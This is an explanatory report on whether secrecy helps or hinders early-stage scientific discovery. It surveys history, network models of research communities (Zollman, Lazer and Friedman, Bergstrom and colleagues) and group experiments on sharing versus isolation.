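# Does secrecy speed up or slow down early-stage scientific discovery?

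## What counts as secrecy, and what counts as early-stage discovery

Secrecy in science means withholding results, methods or the existence of a project from people outside a chosen group. Governments impose it on weapons research, companies use it to protect products, and academics practise it whenever they keep an unfinished idea to themselves. Sociologists, historians and economists have written about secrecy since the 1940s and still disagree about whether it helps or hinders discovery. The question is hardest to answer for early-stage discovery, the beginning of a line of research, when nobody knows what will work.

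The basic dispute is over the value of independence versus feedback. Researchers who cannot see each other's work cannot copy it, and outsiders cannot ridicule ideas they have not heard, so a few closed groups may try more ideas than the same people would in the open. When work is open, critics can catch a mistake while there is still time to change course, and other people can reuse a result instead of finding it again. Both claims can be true, and which matters more depends on what the group hides and at what stage, and on whether one cares about the range of ideas, the date of the first success or how quickly everybody else can build on it.

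### Not telling and not hearing

Secrecy means withholding one's own results, whereas isolated researchers do not receive other people's results, whether or not they share their own. Scientists at a classified laboratory may publish nothing but still read all of public science, while a hermit may neither publish nor read.

Secrecy and isolation are worth distinguishing because they have different supposed benefits and different costs. Secrecy protects a group from ridicule, while isolation keeps it from copying others. A group that hides its work but follows every new paper in the field escapes ridicule but may still drift towards whatever approach is in fashion. Secrecy also stops outsiders from catching a group's errors, and isolation leads a group to repeat what others have already done.

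Academic scientists often keep secrets while trying to avoid isolation. The sociologist James Evans studied researchers who work on *Arabidopsis*, a small relative of mustard that plant scientists use as a standard laboratory species. He found that scientists look for other people's intermediate findings while concealing their own, for fear that a rival will publish first, according to a 2010 report in The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog on academic publishing. This strategy works only as long as some people are careless or generous. If everyone withholds their findings, everyone ends up isolated as well. Something like this happened in the United States during the Cold War, when academic and military physicists worked in separate spheres and, according to *States of Secrecy* (Vermeir and Margócsy, 2012), sometimes discovered the same results twice.

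### Four ways in which closed settings differ

A closed setting is a project, laboratory or meeting where outsiders cannot see the work in progress. Closed settings differ in whom they exclude, what they withhold and for how long, and whether the researchers chose the arrangement.

A secret can be shared by a handful of people or by a very large group. Henry Oldenburg, later the first secretary of the Royal Society, sent a secret to his friend Samuel Hartlib and told him to share it only with the chemist Robert Boyle, who Oldenburg was sure would tell only Lady Ranelagh. At the other extreme, Vermeir and Margócsy describe how American weapons scientists built up a classified world with its own journals and peer review, where papers were refereed, but only by insiders. Some secret projects are also compartmentalised, meaning that each member knows only what their own task requires, as in the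 wartime nuclear research run by General Leslie Groves. This isolates members from one another as well as from the outside world, so a large compartmentalised project may offer them less criticism than a small one in which everybody talks.

Insiders also differ in what they withhold. They may publish a result but keep back the method, or describe a method but keep back the data. An outsider who learns that something works, but not how, still learns which direction is worth trying. Hiding a project's existence denies them even that, but it is hard to do. In 1941 the Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov noticed that American researchers had suddenly gone quiet about nuclear physics, and he inferred from their silence that an atomic bomb might be possible.

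Secrecy also varies in how long it lasts. Boudreau and Lakhani (2015), in *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, point out that academic science, the patent system and open-source software all push innovators to disclose what they know, and that the essential difference is when. Intermediate disclosure means sharing partial results during the work, and final disclosure means sharing results only once it is finished. On this view, a university laboratory that shares nothing until its paper appears is closed for a year or two and then open, while a classified one may stay closed for decades. Boudreau and Lakhani see a trade-off, because early sharing gives other people more to build on but may leave the innovator with less reason to make the effort. Many scientists who look secretive only want to control when they disclose. Biagioli (2012), in *From ciphers to confidentiality*,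 argues that some of their behaviour is a protective response to the risks of publishing, not an attempt to make as much money as possible from what they know.

Secrecy can be chosen or imposed. In 1940 British and American physicists voluntarily stopped publishing on nuclear fission, but their successors in the weapons laboratories worked under rules written by the state. The difference presumably affects morale, but it affects the evidence more. Scientists may choose to hide a project because it looks unusually promising, or because it looks too weak to show anyone. Simply comparing secret and open projects therefore mixes the effect of secrecy with the reasons for it. Economists get round this with natural experiments, which here are events or rule changes that alter secrecy for some researchers and not others. They can then compare the two groups.

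### The stage before anyone knows which approach works

In this report, early-stage discovery means the phase of research before anyone knows which approach works. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, which national statisticians use to measure research, classifies research mainly by purpose, so its categories don't match this definition exactly. Basic research seeks new knowledge without a particular application in view. Applied research seeks new knowledge for a specific practical aim. Experimental development uses existing knowledge to make new products or processes, or to improve old ones. A chemist who measures a well-understood quantity to one more decimal place may be doing basic research, but the work isn't early-stage. A team that wants a vaccine for a disease that doesn't have one is doing applied research, but may not know where to start.

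The manual also warns against treating its three types as a sequence, since development can inform basic research and basic research can lead straight to a product. A long project can therefore return to the early stage when its chosen approach fails.

Uncertainty is a better criterion for early-stage discovery. The OECD requires it for all research and development, because nobody can fix the outcome, cost and duration precisely at the outset. But the kind of uncertainty changes as work goes on. Engineers who build a prototype to test a risky technical concept do not know whether the idea will work at all. By the time they build a pre-production unit to obtain a safety certificate, they mostly do know, and the OECD no longer counts the work as research and development. A good deal of work falls between these two stages, when people have settled on the approach and are arguing about money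 and dates.

Economists noticed early that early-stage discovery and later development call for different management. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, asked how many competing projects a sponsor such as the US Air Force should run. The case for parallel projects was clearest when the advance sought was large, when it was quite uncertain which alternative was best, and when prototypes cost little compared with the whole system. The first two conditions fairly describe early-stage discovery. At that stage, a second team on a different path may turn out to be the one that is right, whereas in development it is mostly an added expense.

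Groups that hide their work from one another also run parallel paths, but no sponsor makes sure the paths differ. Five secret teams might try five approaches or all try the obvious one. Which kind of sharing helps may depend on the stage of the work. Summarizing Boudreau and Lakhani's research for policymakers, Innovation Growth Lab suggests intermediate disclosure where an effective solution already exists, and final disclosure where none does.

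Any definition of this kind is hard to apply at the time, because people often believe they know the right approach and it becomes obvious only later that they did not. Open disagreement among competent researchers is probably the best sign that a field is still at an early stage, though researchers can also agree and be wrong.

### Exploration, exploitation and rugged problems

Suppose everyone on a street drives to work in the same town centre. One neighbour leaves five minutes earlier and takes a side road. This is exploitation, which means improving the best approach known so far. Another neighbour tries the train. This is exploration, which means trying approaches that differ from the best known one. The train is quicker, but on the first morning she misses her connection and arrives late.

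Trying different side roads will never turn the drive into a train journey. That makes the commute a rugged problem, one with many decent solutions that small improvements cannot turn into the best one. The name comes from models that represent all possible solutions as a landscape in which height stands for quality. *Copy or collaborate?* (Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson, 2025) uses such a model. Its simulated searchers see only the ground near them and keep stepping uphill, so many of them end up on a minor peak from which every visible step leads down.

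Suppose now that the neighbours compare times every evening. Within two weeks they all take the fastest driver's route, and nobody tries the train again. This is premature convergence, in which a community settles on one approach before anyone has properly tried a better one.

*Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) gives the classic account of why this happens so easily. The rewards of exploration are less certain, arrive later and often go to someone other than the explorer. Each improvement in a familiar activity also makes it more rewarding, until people can be so good at an inferior method that a superior one, in which they have no experience, looks like a mistake.

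March also built a small simulation in which fifty people hold beliefs about thirty yes-or-no facts. Their organisation has an official view on each fact, blank at the start. People gradually adopt the official view, while it shifts towards the majority opinion of the members who are currently more accurate than it is. Eventually everyone agrees. When people adopt the official view quickly, they reach agreement sooner but with more errors, because the organisation can learn only from members who differ from it, and soon none are left.

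By far the best results in March's model came when individuals were slow to adopt the official view and the organisation was quick to learn from them. This amounts to partial isolation combined with prompt disclosure. It is not an argument for secrecy, because the slow learners hide nothing from the organisation.

### What a study can measure

"Faster discovery" can mean several things, and a researcher who wants to test the effect of secrecy has to pick something to count.

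| Outcome | What a study counts | On the commuters' street |
|---|---|---|
| Range of approaches | How many different approaches people try | Ways of getting to town that anyone has tried |
| Time to first success | How long it takes until somebody has a solution that works | Days until someone gets in under half an hour |
| Best result | The quality of the best solution anyone finds | The shortest journey anyone manages |
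| Correctness | How many of the reported results hold up | Whether the boasted times survive a stopwatch |
| Follow-on work | Later research that builds on a given result | Neighbours who take up the train and find better connections |

A group can score well on one of these measures and badly on another. If the woman who tried the train goes back to it, halves her journey and tells nobody, the street has a wider range of approaches and a better top result, but no follow-on work. A wide range doesn't guarantee quality either. March warned that organisations that only explore end up with too many undeveloped ideas.

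A discovery made in secret also has two dates, the day the group found the answer and the day outsiders learned of it. A historian who uses the earlier date may conclude that the secret work was fast. But outsiders can start building on the answer only after the later date, and most of the checking that would show whether it was correct has to wait until then too.

Akçakır and colleagues simulated groups of sixteen searchers on a rugged landscape a thousand times. When searchers copied their most successful colleague, the group's best solution was worse than when they shared nothing, but the average member's solution was better. They note that an engineering team may need only one member to make the breakthrough, while a hive gains little if only one bee finds food. They also tested a kind of contact in which searchers asked colleagues what improvements they could see from the asker's own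 position. Groups that relied mainly on this found better solutions than solitary searchers did. So, at least in a simulation, the harm came from copying, and the feedback that open work provides need not reduce variety.

### Merton's norm and the historians' reply

The American sociologist Robert Merton made the classic case for openness in *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942). He described four norms that scientists regard as binding, including "communism", by which he meant common ownership. He argued that discoveries grow out of many people's work and so belong to the community. The discoverer can claim only recognition, which depends on publication, so scientists have both a duty to publish and a personal interest in doing so. Secrecy, Merton wrote, "is the antithesis of this norm". His example of an offender was Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century natural philosopher who kept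 important discoveries to himself. People admired Cavendish's talent and perhaps his modesty, but also thought him selfish.

Merton inferred the norm from what scientists wrote and from what made them indignant. He thought the norms served the growth of knowledge, but he did not measure whether open communities discover things sooner. *Merton's 'Norms' in Political and Intellectual Context* (2007) traces his argument partly to political disputes with the Left over whether science was a model for society. Merton expected scientists to compete and then share what they found. Because the norm applies to findings, a laboratory could hide its notebooks for two years, then publish everything, and still comply.

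Historians have since replied that secrecy was part of science all along. In their introduction to a collection of essays on the subject, Vermeir and Margócsy observe that the study of scientific secrecy began with the claim that science had no secrecy. Their survey covers late medieval guilds, which treated craft knowledge as property; the Spanish empire, which used secrecy to protect its monopoly on transatlantic trade; and modern biotechnology companies. Even patents, which people now think of as protection given in return for disclosure, did not routinely require disclosure until after the American and French revolutions.

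Vermeir and Margócsy also argue that secrecy binds people together as well as shutting people out. Those who share a secret tend to trust one another, which helps anyone who wants to try out a half-formed idea. But secrecy also makes whatever it hides seem better than it is. Alchemists who traded secrets were often disappointed by what they received, and Vermeir and Margócsy note that secrecy can sustain mediocre or nonsensical beliefs in science as well as in the occult.

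Science has advanced despite a long history of secrecy, but that doesn't show that secrecy helped. The historian Stephan Epstein came closest to claiming that it did. He argued that craft secrets gave inventors a reason to invent before modern patents existed, and that apprenticeship kept their knowledge from dying with them. These points about incentives and passing on knowledge don't establish whether guildsmen tried a wider range of methods than they would have tried in the open.

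## What models of research communities predict

Suppose ten research groups are looking for a treatment for the same disease, and each has a 10% chance of picking the right approach. If they choose independently, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. If nine of them copy the tenth, the chance is only 10%, because all ten are trying the same approach.

Now suppose everyone already knows the right approach, but the discovery takes three steps that must be found in order. Each of the ten groups has a 20% chance per year of finding its next step. If the groups share every step, the chance that at least one finds the next step in a given year is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%, and they finish in about 3.4 years on average. If they share nothing, each group must find all three steps itself, which takes 15 years on average. The fastest of the ten takes about 6.0 years on average.

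Independent groups do better in the disease example only because sharing there means copying an untested guess. Groups that talk could instead agree to try different approaches. If there were exactly ten approaches and one was right, ten groups that each took a different one would be certain to include it. Ten groups choosing independently would all miss it 35% of the time, because some would choose the same approach.

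Sharing is faster in the other example because the steps come in sequence. With a single step, researchers would have nothing to share before the end, so secrecy would cause no delay. The delay grows with the number of steps.

| Steps in the discovery | Average years if ten groups share each step | Average years for the fastest of ten sealed groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
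| 3 | 3.4 | 6.0 |

The arithmetic also assumes that every shared step is correct and that no group quits when it sees how its rivals are doing. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have built models that drop one of these assumptions.

### When bad luck spreads

In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, the philosopher Kevin Zollman (2007) asked what happens when honest results can mislead. He imagined four medical researchers and a new treatment that may be better or worse than the usual one. The researchers put the probability that it is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each works on whichever treatment she thinks is better, so only the last two test the new one.

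The new treatment really is better, but both trials happen to come out slightly against it. Such a result has a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse, so by Bayes' rule each one multiplies the odds in the treatment's favour by two thirds. Once all four researchers have heard both results, even the most optimistic gives the new treatment only a 0.46 probability of being better, down from 0.66, so they all go back to the old one. They already understand the old treatment well, so using it teaches them nothing about the new one, and they never find out that they were wrong. The chance of both trials going this way is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%.

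If the optimist had seen only her own result, her confidence would have dropped to about 0.56 and she would have run another trial, which might have corrected the error.

Zollman turned this example into a simulation, using a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. It runs as follows.

1. Each scientist starts with a random degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that the new method is better.
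2. She tries whichever method she currently thinks better, a fixed number of times.
3. She looks at her own results and those of the scientists she is linked to, and updates her belief by Bayes' rule.
4. The scientists repeat this until they have all given up the new method, or until every one of them is more than 99.99% sure that it is better.

In the standard version, the old method works 50% of the time. The scientists know that the new one works either 50.1% or 49.9% of the time, but don't know which. Each success with the new method therefore multiplies the odds that it is better by only 0.501/0.499, or about 1.004, and each failure divides them by the same amount. Even when the new method is better, a batch of 1,000 trials contains more failures than successes about 46% of the time.

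Zollman compared three patterns of communication. In a ring, each scientist sees the results of two neighbours. A wheel is a ring in which one scientist also exchanges results with everyone. In a complete network, everyone sees all the results. He ran each pattern 10,000 times at each group size. The ring settled on the better method most often and the complete network least often, but the complete network was by far the fastest. He then tried every possible network of up to six people. Of the six-person networks, four of the five most accurate had so few links that removing any one would have split the group in two. The five fastest were complete or nearly complete.

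The complete network fails because everyone reacts to the same unlucky batch at the same time. After a disappointing round, about four times as many people switched methods in a complete group of six as in the most reliable group of six. When only one person was still trying the new method, the complete group was almost three times as likely to have nobody trying it a round later. In a ring, only two neighbours see an unlucky batch, so others keep collecting evidence. Good results spread just as slowly as bad ones, which is why the ring takes so long.

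Researchers can get stuck on the old treatment when the new one is better only because using the old one reveals nothing about the new one. If it did provide such evidence, they could correct their mistake without meaning to. If the old treatment really is better, everyone reaches the right answer however the researchers are connected, and having fewer links only delays it.

Zollman also recommended limiting information only if this could be done "without making the network disconnected". In the ring, someone who continues to believe in the new method eventually persuades her neighbours, who then persuade theirs. A laboratory that kept its results secret permanently would not persuade anyone else.

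Links in these networks run both ways, so cutting one stops a scientist both from sharing her results and from hearing other people's. The optimist in the four-person example kept going because she did not hear the other result. Whether she published her own would have made no difference to her. A laboratory that reads everything and publishes nothing hears all the bad news and may give up along with everyone else. Its secrecy only protects outsiders from its own unlucky results. So the model supports some isolation, but it gives very little support for secrecy in a group that follows the open literature.

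### How hard the problem has to be

Other philosophers cited Zollman's result as a reason to think that scientists might do better with less communication. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran his simulation with a much wider range of settings and found that the ring's advantage mostly disappeared.

The ring's advantage over the complete network depended first on how much better the new method was. With ten scientists and batches of 1,000 trials, the ring was less than two percentage points more reliable when the new method worked 51% of the time, and no more reliable when it worked 52.5% of the time. The advantage disappeared because the evidence quickly gets clearer as the new method's success rate rises. A batch of 1,000 trials makes the new method look worse than the old one about 25% of the time when its true rate is 51%, but only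 about 5% of the time when it is 52.5%.

Larger groups also lost the advantage, because they collect more data. With 100 scientists and Zollman's original success rates, the complete network found the better method in 99.12% of runs and took 20 rounds on average. The ring found it every time, but took 1,977 rounds. Few funders would wait a hundred times as long to remove a risk of less than 1%. Small batches favoured the ring, because scientists who update after every few trials see more misleading streaks.

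Rosenstock and colleagues concluded that less communication helps only when the group is small, the samples are small and the rival methods are hard to tell apart. They never found that more communication gave better results in Zollman's own model, but it does in related models. In some simulations by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman, scientists spend much of their time on the option that currently looks worse, and full communication then gives better results than a ring. Full communication also does better than a ring when some scientists are biased and only want to persuade the others.

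Early-stage research often has few groups and small samples, so it may fall within the narrow range where isolation helps. But early approaches are not usually hard to tell apart in Zollman's sense. Often one works and the rest don't work at all, and a few decent experiments will show which. With success rates of 50% and 50.1%, a community that picks the wrong treatment cures one fewer patient in a thousand, so isolation is most useful in the standard model when a wrong choice does the least harm. The harm can be greater if samples are very small, since the ring then helps even when the methods differ more.

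Because nobody knows which model settings match a real scientific field, Rosenstock and colleagues argued only that we should be less confident that the effect is common. They also found the remedy strange, because it works only where good data are scarce, yet it requires scientists to ignore some of the data they have. They preferred to let everyone see all the data and have some researchers keep testing the unpopular theory, or to require more evidence before anyone accepts or rejects a theory.

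Zollman (2025) similarly writes in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, a review of the field, that there is no simple relationship between a network's structure and what its members come to believe. He adds that even whether more connections are good or bad depends on the learning problem.

### Copying answers on rugged problems

Premature convergence can also happen without misleading data. In *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation*, the political scientist David Lazer and the computer scientist Allan Friedman (2007) built a model where everyone can see exactly how good each solution is. A solution is a string of yes-or-no choices, and the value of each choice depends on several of the others. This makes the problem rugged, meaning that a change that helps in one combination can do harm in another.

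In each round, a searcher looks at the solutions of the people she is linked to. If the best solution among them is better than hers, she copies it. Otherwise she changes one of her choices at random and keeps the change if it improves her solution.

When everyone is linked to everyone, the best early solution spreads to the whole group almost at once. Everyone then makes small changes to the same string, and the group soon reaches a peak, a solution that no single change can improve. When the searchers stand in a line and see only their immediate neighbours, a good solution takes many rounds to travel its length. Searchers further along spend that time improving different solutions, and may have found a better one by the time it arrives. The fully linked group therefore does better than the line at first but worse in the long run. On a smooth problem with only one peak, the line loses its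 long-run advantage because every series of improvements leads to the same solution.

Lazer and Friedman's model fits early-stage discovery better than Zollman's model of two treatments, because a field with many half-understood approaches has more than two options, and the first one to work is often not the best. Their result also doesn't require the approaches to be almost equally good. But it depends on searchers copying the best solution outright whenever it beats their own, and a scientist who reads about a rival's success can learn from it and still stick with her own approach.

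The line network in Lazer and Friedman's model delays information without blocking it, as Zollman's ring does. If the searchers never saw one another's solutions, their average solution would be worse, as it was when Akçakır and colleagues' simulated searchers shared nothing. The long-run benefit depends on searchers working apart for a time and on the best solution they find eventually reaching everyone.

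Copying can do harm even among perfectly rational people who see each other's conclusions but not the evidence. Zollman gives the example of a bag that contains mostly red or mostly blue marbles. People take turns to draw three marbles in private and then announce which colour they think is in the majority. Suppose you are fourth in line and draw two blue marbles and one red. The three people before you have all said "red". The first of them must have drawn at least two red marbles, which cancels out or outweighs your own draw, and the other two announcements make red a little more likely. So you say "red", and so does everybody after you. You learned almost nothing from the third person's announcement, because she would have said "red" whatever she drew.

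Economists call this an information cascade. It wouldn't happen if people showed their marbles, because the group could count them. Something similar could happen when research groups reveal which approach they have chosen but not their data. Other groups would then have a reason to follow them but couldn't check whether the data supported the choice. Either complete secrecy or complete openness would prevent this.

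Sharing conclusions can still help. Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026), in *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, simulated chemists choosing between two eighteenth-century theories of combustion. In one theory, a burning substance loses mass because it gives off phlogiston. In the other, it gains mass because it takes up oxygen. Half of the chemists could observe only the gas, and half only the change in mass, which distinguishes the theories. When the two groups shared only what each theory predicted, the gas observers continued to favour phlogiston. When they also shared which theory they favoured and how strongly, both groups came to favour oxygen. Following the mass observers helped the gas observers because the mass observers had the decisive evidence and were right. In the marble example, the people at the front of the line had no better evidence than anyone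 else.

### Following whatever looks successful

Searchers in Lazer and Friedman's model know which solution is best, but scientists have to judge theories by the data they have, and a poor theory can fit those data well. Louis and Dubova (2026) ran 2,301 simulations in *Nothing Deceives Like Success* to study what happens when scientists copy theories that only look successful.

Louis and Dubova's artificial world is a space of three to eight variables, with patches of real structure surrounded by noise. Between 20 and 200 scientists run 2,500 experiments in it over 300 rounds. Each scientist's theory is a tiny neural network, trained to reproduce her data in compressed form. Scientists exchange data, and some replace part of their theory with part of a colleague's. Louis and Dubova varied how strongly the scientists preferred to copy from colleagues whose theories seemed to perform best.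 They then measured each theory's perceived success by how well it fitted the data the scientists had gathered, and its actual success by how well it fitted fresh samples from the world that the scientists never saw.

Simulated scientists overestimated their theories whatever they did, and more so in more complex worlds. A strong preference for apparent success increased this overestimation and narrowed the search. Within a community, the spread in predictions between scientists' theories was about a quarter as large when the preference was strong as when it was weak.

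A stronger preference for apparent success was associated with higher quality in the worst quarter of theories (a correlation of 0.36) and lower quality in the best quarter (−0.57), while average quality barely changed. Copying got rid of bad theories, but it also removed the variety from which an excellent one might have come, so on balance it hurts a field that needs only one breakthrough.

Louis and Dubova also let an optimiser choose how the scientists should learn from each other to make their theories look as successful as possible. Compared with randomly chosen settings, its choices ranked at the 81st percentile for perceived success but the 32nd for actual success. It chose strong copying and the most flexible theories available, which are good at fitting noise.

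The simulations don't test secrecy, so their results don support it. The scientists exchange data throughout, and only their choice of whom to copy varies. The same pattern could arise inside a large, closed laboratory that ignored all outside work, if everyone there copied the same star colleague. Secrecy might also make the gap between perceived and actual success harder to spot, because outsiders with different data are most likely to notice it.

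The model is highly simplified in other ways. All the scientists in a run learn from one another in the same way, and each can hold only one theory at a time. Louis and Dubova caution that their results may have little application to real science, where nobody knows how the world is structured or how good scientists are at building theories.

### Other ways to keep alternatives alive

These models share a mechanism that philosophers call transient diversity. A community does well if its members try different things for a while and then agree. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many apparently unrelated ways of improving group decisions work like this. A group keeps different solutions under consideration for longer when its members are slow to change their habits, garble what they pass on, or have few contacts.

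If that is right, isolation is one option among several, and it seems to have large drawbacks. In Zollman's model, stubbornness has the same effect while everyone can still see all the data. Scientists who start with strong convictions take longer to persuade, so someone is still testing the new method when better evidence arrives. Combining stubbornness with isolation is a mistake, because stubborn scientists who also hear little may never agree. On rugged problems, where many solutions can't be improved by small changes, searchers who copy any better solution they come across, rather than always the best one, can also end up ahead.

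A community can also include a few people who ignore the consensus. In *Scientific discovery in a model-centric framework*, Devezer, Nardin and colleagues (2018) simulated scientists looking for the true statistical model among fourteen candidates. Some scientists test small changes to the accepted model, some add complications to it, and some only repeat the previous experiment. Mavericks pick a candidate at random, regardless of what anyone else believes. Mavericks sped up the discovery of the true model, but a mixed population did best when Devezer and colleagues also counted whether the community stayed with the truth after finding it. The mavericks know the consensus but behave as if they were isolated, and everyone else still sees their results.

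Diversity also has drawbacks. Time spent on alternatives is wasted if the leading approach is already right, and *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* warns of the harm done when scientists are slow to agree on a theory that works. The remedies it describes as promising include having funding bodies coordinate research topics and requiring industry to share its research. Pöyhönen (2017), in *Value of cognitive diversity in science*, used a different kind of model and found that diversity and learning from others helped only on sufficiently difficult problems. Some laboratory tests on human groups have produced similar results.

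The models give a fairly good reason to protect variety in early-stage research, but a much weaker reason to do it by hiding results. A funder can preserve variety by paying one team to continue with an unfashionable approach, while all the teams still share their data. Isolation makes more sense where no such funder exists, or where researchers can't help being swayed by what they read.

### Sharing that drives rivals away

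In the three-step example, all ten groups kept working until the end, but real scientists can leave. *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* (Bergstrom, Foster and Song, 2016) uses game theory to show that the option to leave can make discovery slower under intermediate disclosure than under final disclosure, even without misleading data or copying.

In their model, scientists decide whether to join a race to solve a big problem. Each has some amount of "scientific capital", which covers ability, money, equipment and contacts, and someone with twice as much is twice as likely to solve the problem in any short period. The first to publish a solution gets the whole reward. Everyone who joins pays a fixed entry cost and gives up other work for as long as the race lasts. A scientist's expected gain from joining comes to

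(V − xd) × h/H − F

where V is the reward, d is the difficulty of the problem, x is the value of the other work she gives up per unit of capital and time, h is her own capital, H is the total capital of everyone in the race, and F is the entry cost. She joins if the result is at least zero. Stronger competitors make H larger and so make joining less attractive.

Bergstrom and colleagues describe two microbiologists, Daniela and Elton, who want to know how a songbird bacterium has begun to infect ducks and geese. They must first find the mutations responsible and then work out how those mutations act. Daniela has a capital of 10 and Elton has 6. Both stages have a difficulty of 15, and the other work is worth 1. The first stage is worth 60 and has an entry cost of 1, while the second is worth 30 and has an entry cost of 6.

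If scientists can publish partial results, each stage is a separate race. Both microbiologists enter the first. Elton's expected gain from entering the second would be (30 − 15) × 6/16 − 6, or about −0.4, so he goes back to his usual work and Daniela continues alone. If only a complete solution counts, the race has one large reward at the end, and Elton competes in both stages.

With these numbers, solving the problem takes 2.44 units of time on average with sharing and 2.31 without. Sharing saves time in the first stage because whoever is behind can catch up at once, but it loses more time in the second because only one person is left.

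The difference is only about 5%, and it depends on Elton's narrow decision to leave. If entering the second stage had cost 5 instead of 6, he would have stayed, and sharing would have brought the average down to about 1.88. A grant of 0.4 to Elton would have done the same. The field slows in this example because the reward for the second stage is too small to keep Elton in the race, and secrecy helps only because it combines that reward with the larger one. A funder who knew which stage people were avoiding could pay more for it, but funders often don't know this at the start of a line of research.

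The model also predicts that scientists will publish a partial result at once if it is valuable or was easy to get, if they face strong competition, or if they have little capital. A scientist in a weak position takes the credit she can be sure of. A well-equipped laboratory with few serious rivals has more reason to withhold a partial result and start on the next stage, so the laboratories that are furthest ahead may be the most likely to keep their results secret.

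Bergstrom and colleagues show that sharing can slow science down once people are free to leave, though they don't claim that it usually does. They note that Boudreau and Lakhani saw more people take part in an experiment when nobody disclosed partial results. Whether the extra participants make up for the lost sharing depends on how many there are and how much each can contribute, and this can't be determined from a model alone.

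## Laboratory experiments on groups that share or work apart

Researchers give groups of volunteers the same problem and control how much each volunteer sees of the others' work. They do this to learn how people use each other's answers, which simulations can't show because their simulated scientists copy one another by fixed rules. Real people can ignore a colleague's better answer, or combine part of it with their own.

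### Finding the shortest route

Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018), in *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, asked people in groups of three to each find the shortest round trip through 25 cities on a map, which is a rugged problem. Each person had 17 attempts per map, of up to 50 seconds each, and could see the length of their previous route. Members of some groups saw each other's latest routes on every attempt, others only on every third attempt, and others never.

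| | Contact every round | Contact every third round | No contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials in which the group found the shortest route | 33.3% | 48.3% | 44.1% |
| Different routes per group, out of a possible 51 | 21.4 | 27.5 | 30.5 |
| Attempts that came close (22 or 23 correct legs out of 25) | 18.5% | 10.6% | 8.0% |
| Close attempts that the person then improved | 2.9% | 8.9% | 7.1% |
| Trials in which the group found the shortest route when people could reload their best one | 39.1% | 39.3% | 38.1% |

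People in constant contact copied good routes from each other, so they often came close to the shortest route, but they settled too early and seldom found it. People with no contact tried the most routes, but many of them were working on poor ones, and their average route was the worst in the three conditions.

Groups with intermittent contact found routes that were, on average, as good as those of groups with constant contact, and their routes stayed much more varied. Members' routes drifted apart while they worked alone and became more alike when they saw each other's work. The biggest improvements came on the rounds with contact, even for the person who already had the group's best route. She had no better route to copy, but a colleague whose route was longer overall may have found a shorter way through one part of the map. Under constant contact she would have seen fewer such alternatives,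 because the group's routes were more alike.

People with intermittent contact got close to the answer more often than people working in isolation, and were more willing to keep changing their routes than people in constant contact. Per thousand attempts, people improved a route that was already close to the answer about nine times with intermittent contact, six times with no contact and five times with constant contact.

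After Bernstein and colleagues adjusted for the map, practice and ability, groups with intermittent contact found the shortest route significantly more often than groups with constant contact. The difference between intermittent contact and no contact could easily be chance. The results for route length are firmer. A group's best route was reliably shorter with intermittent or no contact than with constant contact, and its average route was reliably longer with no contact than with intermittent or constant contact. The experiment is good evidence that constant contact makes a group's best answer worse. It also shows that intermittent contact produces a better average answer than complete isolation, but not that it produces a better best answer.

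In a second set of trials, people could reload their own best route with one click. With this option, the groups tried 20% to 29% fewer different routes, depending on the condition, and their average routes improved. But intermittent contact no longer gave groups an advantage in finding the shortest route. People went back to their saved route when they were alone, so they had less to learn from each other when contact resumed. In the intermittent groups, the share of close attempts that people improved fell from 8.9% to 2.2%.

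Scientists keep records of their best results, so the trials with saved routes are arguably the more realistic ones. In those trials, working together or apart made almost no difference to whether people found the shortest route. A laboratory that shuts out everyone else's ideas can still settle on an idea too early.

### Why better-connected groups sometimes do better

In *Collaborative learning in networks*, Mason and Watts (2012) ran 256 online experiments in which groups of 16 people searched a map for the point with the highest reward. Sharing raised average success because good solutions spread. Groups whose networks spread information quickly also did better than groups with slow networks, even though the problem had features thought to favour slow ones.

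*Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (Derex and Boyd, 2016) found a large advantage for limited contact. Groups of six students tried to cure a virtual virus by mixing three ingredients at a time. Certain mixtures unlocked a new ingredient, which made better remedies possible and could lead to another new ingredient. The new ingredients came in two separate lines, and after three steps along either line, players could make further progress only by combining the third ingredients from both lines.

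In the fully connected groups, everyone saw everyone else's remedies after each of 72 trials. The partly connected groups worked as three separate pairs for the first 36 trials, then members took turns visiting another pair for three trials. Seven of the twelve partly connected groups found both of the ingredients they needed and combined them. None of the twelve fully connected groups found both. The fully connected groups had better remedies early on, but reached their best one after only 35 trials on average. Once a group had advanced along one line, the first remedies on the other line scored worse than its existing ones, so nobody had a reason to develop them.

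Isolation did not always produce variety. In three of the twelve partly connected groups, all three pairs chose the same line, about as many as one would expect if each pair had chosen at random. In two more groups, the pairs started on different lines, but those on the less successful line abandoned it after a visit. Derex and Boyd designed the game so that nobody could win without both lines. Their experiment shows how early contact can prevent discoveries that require both lines, but not how common such discoveries are in science.

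Derex and Boyd attribute the conflict with Mason and Watts's results to the difference between the tasks. On Mason and Watts's map, a player could jump to any point at any time, so one lucky guess could free a group stuck on a minor peak. In the remedy game, the best mixtures weren't available until somebody had made the earlier inventions, and jumping to the neglected line only lowered a player's score.

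Simulations support the idea that the task matters. In *Collective search on rugged landscapes*, Barkoczi, Analytis and Wu (2016) tested the same kinds of searchers on 15 problems. On problems like Lazer and Friedman's, groups with few links ended up ahead. On Mason and Watts's map, fully linked groups led early and the others later caught up. The number of minor peaks didn't explain the difference, because Mason and Watts's map had about as many as one of the problems on which groups with few links did better. Searchers did best by a large margin when they occasionally jumped to a random solution, which they can do without limiting contact.

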